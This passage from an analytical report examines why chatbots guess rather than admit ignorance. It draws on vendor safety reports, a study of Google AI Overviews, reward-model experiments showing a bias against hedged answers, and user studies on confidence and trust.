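The developers' own reports don't identify a cause. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, compares it with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. According to bb.lv's summary, individual claims were correct 23% more often, but factual errors in the answers fell by only 3%. OpenAI stresses that these conversations are not typical of how people use ChatGPT. The improvement is also weak evidence about abstention, because a model can make more correct claims by having learned more facts. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than competing models but still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer.

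In November 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reported the company's lowest "fabrication rate" yet, measured in internal tests of Antigravity, its software for AI agents. Google describes this as part of ongoing work to reduce fabrication but does not explain how it trained the model. Fabrication by an agent doing a long task may be a different problem from inventing an answer to a factual question.

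A new model can differ from its predecessor in training text, size, rewards and instructions all at once, so comparing two releases can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro comes closest, because accuracy stayed almost the same while errors fell by nearly half. That points to a change in when the model answers, and post-training is the obvious place to make one. But a better reward, more examples of abstention, or a step that checks answers before the user sees them could each produce the same scores. The experiments on small models are better evidence about particular methods because the researchers changed one thing at a time.

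### Chatbots with web search

Many people now use models that search the web before answering, which helps with missing facts but creates new ways to be wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test of the summaries Google shows above its search results. The AI company Oumi ran the test for the New York Times with the questions from SimpleQA. The summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3.

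Over the same period, the answers became harder to check. Oumi found that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of Gemini 2's correct answers and 56% of Gemini 3's.

Google's system sometimes found the right page but still gave a wrong answer. It found a website that listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, then answered that there was no record of his induction. For a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism page but named the wrong river. These are failures of faithfulness, because the correct answer was in the text the model had retrieved. Training a model to abstain when it has no answer would not obviously prevent them.

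In another case, the summary said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986. It had drawn on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information, and an honest answer would have mentioned the conflict.

Google called the study seriously flawed, objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Both objections have some merit, and because SimpleQA is hard by design, the error rate for ordinary searches is probably lower than 9%. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI model, which can make mistakes. These problems affect the exact percentages more than the examples, which readers can check by hand.

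HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in early 2026, examines the same weakness in longer conversations, of three turns each, and compares models with and without web search. Among other errors, it records citations to real sources that do not support the claim. These are harder to catch than invented titles, because a reader who does a quick search will find that the source exists.

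### Court filings

Invented citations have also reached the courts, as with the New York firm that paid a $5,000 fine. Such cases show that hallucinations do real harm and that some professionals submit a chatbot's answers without checking them. They don't show how often chatbots invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with a chatbot or how many false citations they caught before filing, and courts may miss others. A rise in known cases could mean that the models have become worse, but it could just as well mean that more lawyers are using them or that judges and opposing lawyers have started to check.

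## Studies of raters and users

Google and OpenAI have released models that guess much less than their predecessors, so developers can evidently reduce guessing. But they have less reason to do so if people prefer confident answers. Raters' preferences can affect a model during post-training, when their choices between answers become a reward. After release, customers who dislike "I don't know" can switch to a chatbot that always has an answer.

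### How preferences become a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. People can't judge every reply a model produces in training, so developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a score instead of text. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss for one pair of replies:

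loss = −ln σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

R is the score, and σ turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that a rater would prefer the first reply. If the chosen reply scores one point higher, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

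This procedure can turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. Suppose raters see pairs of replies that differ only in that one is hedged, and choose the unhedged one 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when σ of the gap is 0.6, which gives unhedged replies a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. A chatbot that maximised this score would never hedge, although 40% of the raters' choices favoured hedging. (Developers usually limit how far the chatbot can move from its starting point, so real training is less extreme.)

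### Raters' bias against hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared the texts that raters chose and rejected in four datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly less common in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%). Raters therefore liked plain statements best and hedges least, but the differences were small. The percentages imply that raters chose a hedged text about 47% of the time.

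The comparison also doesn't hold the answer constant, so raters may have had good reason to reject some hedged texts. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of those expressed with certainty.

The reward model's bias was much stronger. For questions about capital cities, it gave plain wording an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the formula above, the 5.9-point gap between plain wording and hedges corresponds to a prediction that raters would prefer plain wording more than 99% of the time. The chatbots changed in the same direction. Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before RLHF hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often.

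Leng and colleagues attached different confidence scores to two copies of the same reply, so that differences in the answers could not affect the result. One copy got a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the more confident copy, even when raters had rejected the reply.

They tried two remedies, neither of which needs a list of correct answers. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. With Llama 3 8B, this cut calibration error on school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary RLHF, and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

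reward = r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the reply without its stated confidence, a is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to a reply that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 points from a reply that scores one point below. But because r measures what raters like, a persuasive falsehood can score above average, and the formula then rewards confidence in it.

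### Newer reward models

The bias persisted in 2026. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard leaderboard at the time. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, first with the answers unchanged and then with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" added before the correct answer. The table shows the resulting drop in accuracy, in percentage points, before and after a correction.

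| Reward model | Loss from hedging | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The four newer reward models lost more accuracy than DeBERTa, the one Zhou and colleagues had examined, partly because DeBERTa was much less accurate to begin with. All five also tended to prefer a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge, which is the opposite of what a developer should want.

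Fein and colleagues made a simple correction by finding the direction in the reward model's activations that separates hedged from direct answers and removing it. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. After the correction, the models mostly scored direct wording higher when they had ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording higher when they had not. The experiment tested only the reward models, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot trained with a corrected one would hedge when it should.

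Fixing one bias may also worsen another. Raters tend to favour long replies, so developers often penalise length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues, without testing it directly, that this penalty removes hedges because they add words.

All of these reward models are open, but the leading companies don't publish theirs. When a program can check the answer, developers can avoid the problem by rewarding correct answers and penalising errors, as in the training experiments with three-way rewards, so raters' habits matter most for replies that no program can check.

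### How accurate people think the answers are

Users who can't check an answer have to judge it by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well 301 people in the United States do this. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to participants.

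In further trials, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The "matched" columns include only ratings of explanations whose opening phrase happened to match the model's own confidence.

| Model | Calibration error: model | People, ordinary wording | People, matched wording | AUROC: model | People, ordinary wording | People, matched wording |
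|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The choice of questions probably explains some of the overestimation. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so GPT-4o mini got 63% of the questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated how well it did. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how people ranked the answers.

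Longer explanations made people more confident. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People were no better at spotting errors with long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with a single sentence stating the answer and how sure the model was (AUROC 0.57).

Matched wording reduced the difference in AUROC between people and models by about one-third to two-thirds. This result is simulated, because the researchers selected the matching ratings afterwards. They also chose the cut-offs for "sure" and "somewhat sure" that gave the best results, but they report that the improvement does not depend much on the exact cut-offs.

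Judging the models better did not lead participants to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Warning people that an answer is doubtful is of limited use if they have no other source to consult.

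### Falsehoods and admissions of ignorance

Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, asked 300 American crowd workers to choose between two ChatGPT replies. In some pairs, the replies had the same text, but one marked the true statements and crossed out the false ones. In others, one reply admitted that ChatGPT might not know about a recent event and the other gave false information about it, and the instructions told the workers this.

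Half of the participants only chose a reply. The other half chose a reply and then had to say whether a sentence in it was true, waiting 30 seconds if they got it wrong.

| Preference | Choice only | Choice, then a question |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked reply over marked reply | 60% | 51% |
| Falsehood over admission of ignorance | 70% | 68% |

The prospect of a delay reduced the preference for unmarked text but hardly affected the preference for falsehoods. However, this was a weak test of what people do when errors have consequences. The instructions had already said that one reply was false, so most people who chose it (85%) could still answer the question correctly.

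The participants' stated values contradict their choices. In the group that faced the delay, participants rated the importance of providing only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5 on average, and the importance of providing information even if it is incorrect at 1.25. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who praise healthy food but buy junk food. The choices could also be poor evidence of what people want from a chatbot, since nobody in the experiment had asked the question or needed the answer.

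The data have other weaknesses. Each person made five choices, but the statistical test treats the choices as independent. In the same group, participants with a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76% of the time, while the few with more or less education chose the admission of ignorance in 46 of 54 cases. The paper's breakdown by gender also reverses the totals for one experiment, probably because the labels were swapped. The 70% figure is therefore evidence that some people will choose a known falsehood over "I don't know" when the choice has no consequences, but it is not a good estimate of how many would.

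### When errors cost something

Zhou and colleagues also ran a game of 50 rounds. In each round, an imaginary AI called Marvin answered a hard question about a capital city, sometimes with a hedge. Players who relied on the answer gained a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong. They could instead say they would look it up, which scored zero. Half of the answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would score zero, the same as one who always chose to look it up. Each version of the game had 25 players, who learned after every round whether they had decided well.

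When Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time. By the later rounds they relied on 99% of its confident answers and about 1% of its hedged ones. People can evidently use expressed uncertainty well when it is accurate and they lose something by ignoring it.

Two other versions included five misleading answers in the first 20 rounds and none after that.

| Marvin's early mistakes | Right decisions, early rounds | Right decisions, later rounds |
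|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged right answers | 66% | 98% |

Players recovered fully from needless hedging but not from misplaced confidence. According to Zhou and colleagues, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) had found a similar asymmetry in trust, measured by how much money people would bet on an AI's answers. The asymmetry counts against the idea that confident errors are good for business, although the game made caution unusually attractive by letting players look up answers without penalty.

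In a separate test without scores or feedback, people took plain statements as confident ones. They relied on unhedged wording nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on "I'm certain". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends this finding beyond English.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments with six obscure questions about films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in an Asterix film. The researchers picked questions that were likely to make a chatbot invent answers. People who could consult a chatbot were less willing to admit ignorance than people who couldn't, even when its advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy.

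### Trust and behaviour

People's opinions of a chatbot often don't match how they use it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. Several experiments changed one without the other. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that showed the evidence behind each claim in an answer. They reported less trust in the model, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that risk warnings lowered trust in health answers, while people remained just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on them. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a warning led people to "dislike" AI-written text more often but had almost no effect on how often they "liked" or shared it.

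*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more often. Showing it for the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers.

People's choices between two replies are the same kind of data used in RLHF, so they are good evidence about what a reward model will learn but weaker evidence about what people value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that raters may have no real preference and choose only because the task requires it, or may form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. Asking the same person again would reveal some of these choices, because they tend to change.

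Ratings of single answers, like those Steyvers and colleagues collected, show what people infer from the wording, but not whether they would act on the answer or come back the next day. Conversation logs record real use, but not what users believed or did afterwards. Studies that follow people over time come closest to answering the commercial question, but they are rare and small. Chen and Sadeh (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, followed 51 gig drivers who used an AI tool that recommended work schedules, which is very different from asking a chatbot for a fact.

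### Would abstention drive users away?

Wei Xing makes the commercial case against abstention in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, which The Conversation first published in September 2025. Xing argues that users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. Estimating uncertainty would also take much more computation, because the model would have to consider several possible answers to each question. Xing makes an exception for uses such as medical diagnosis and financial trading, where errors cost more than the extra computation.

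The objection about computation applies to methods that need several answers to each question, such as semantic entropy, but not to a small classifier that uses the model's activations or to a model trained to abstain. Stopping early on doubtful answers saves computation.

The 30% figure is also doubtful. Xing bases it on OpenAI's analysis of rare facts in training text, but the 20% in that analysis is an example about birthdays, not a share of users' requests. Many requests, such as rewriting an email, don't depend on obscure facts. A chatbot with web search can also look for an answer before abstaining.

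The claim that users would leave is more plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Xing cites an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements than with displays that presented measurements confidently. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' work also supports the claim, while the Marvin game is evidence against it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reported in May 2026 that most leading models still rarely declined to answer, which kept coverage high but led to more errors.

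Since then, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has topped the AA-Omniscience index while giving no full answer to roughly a third of its questions. Those questions are much harder than most questions people ask, so an ordinary user would see far fewer abstentions. Google was willing to build such a model, which suggests it doesn't expect caution to ruin the product, but a benchmark doesn't measure how customers react.

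A company could test whether abstaining more often drives users away by giving randomly chosen users a version that does so and counting how many keep using it. No company seems to have published such a test. It would have to run long enough for people to learn how useful the model's "I don't know" is. Players took about 20 rounds to learn this with Marvin, even with feedback after every answer.
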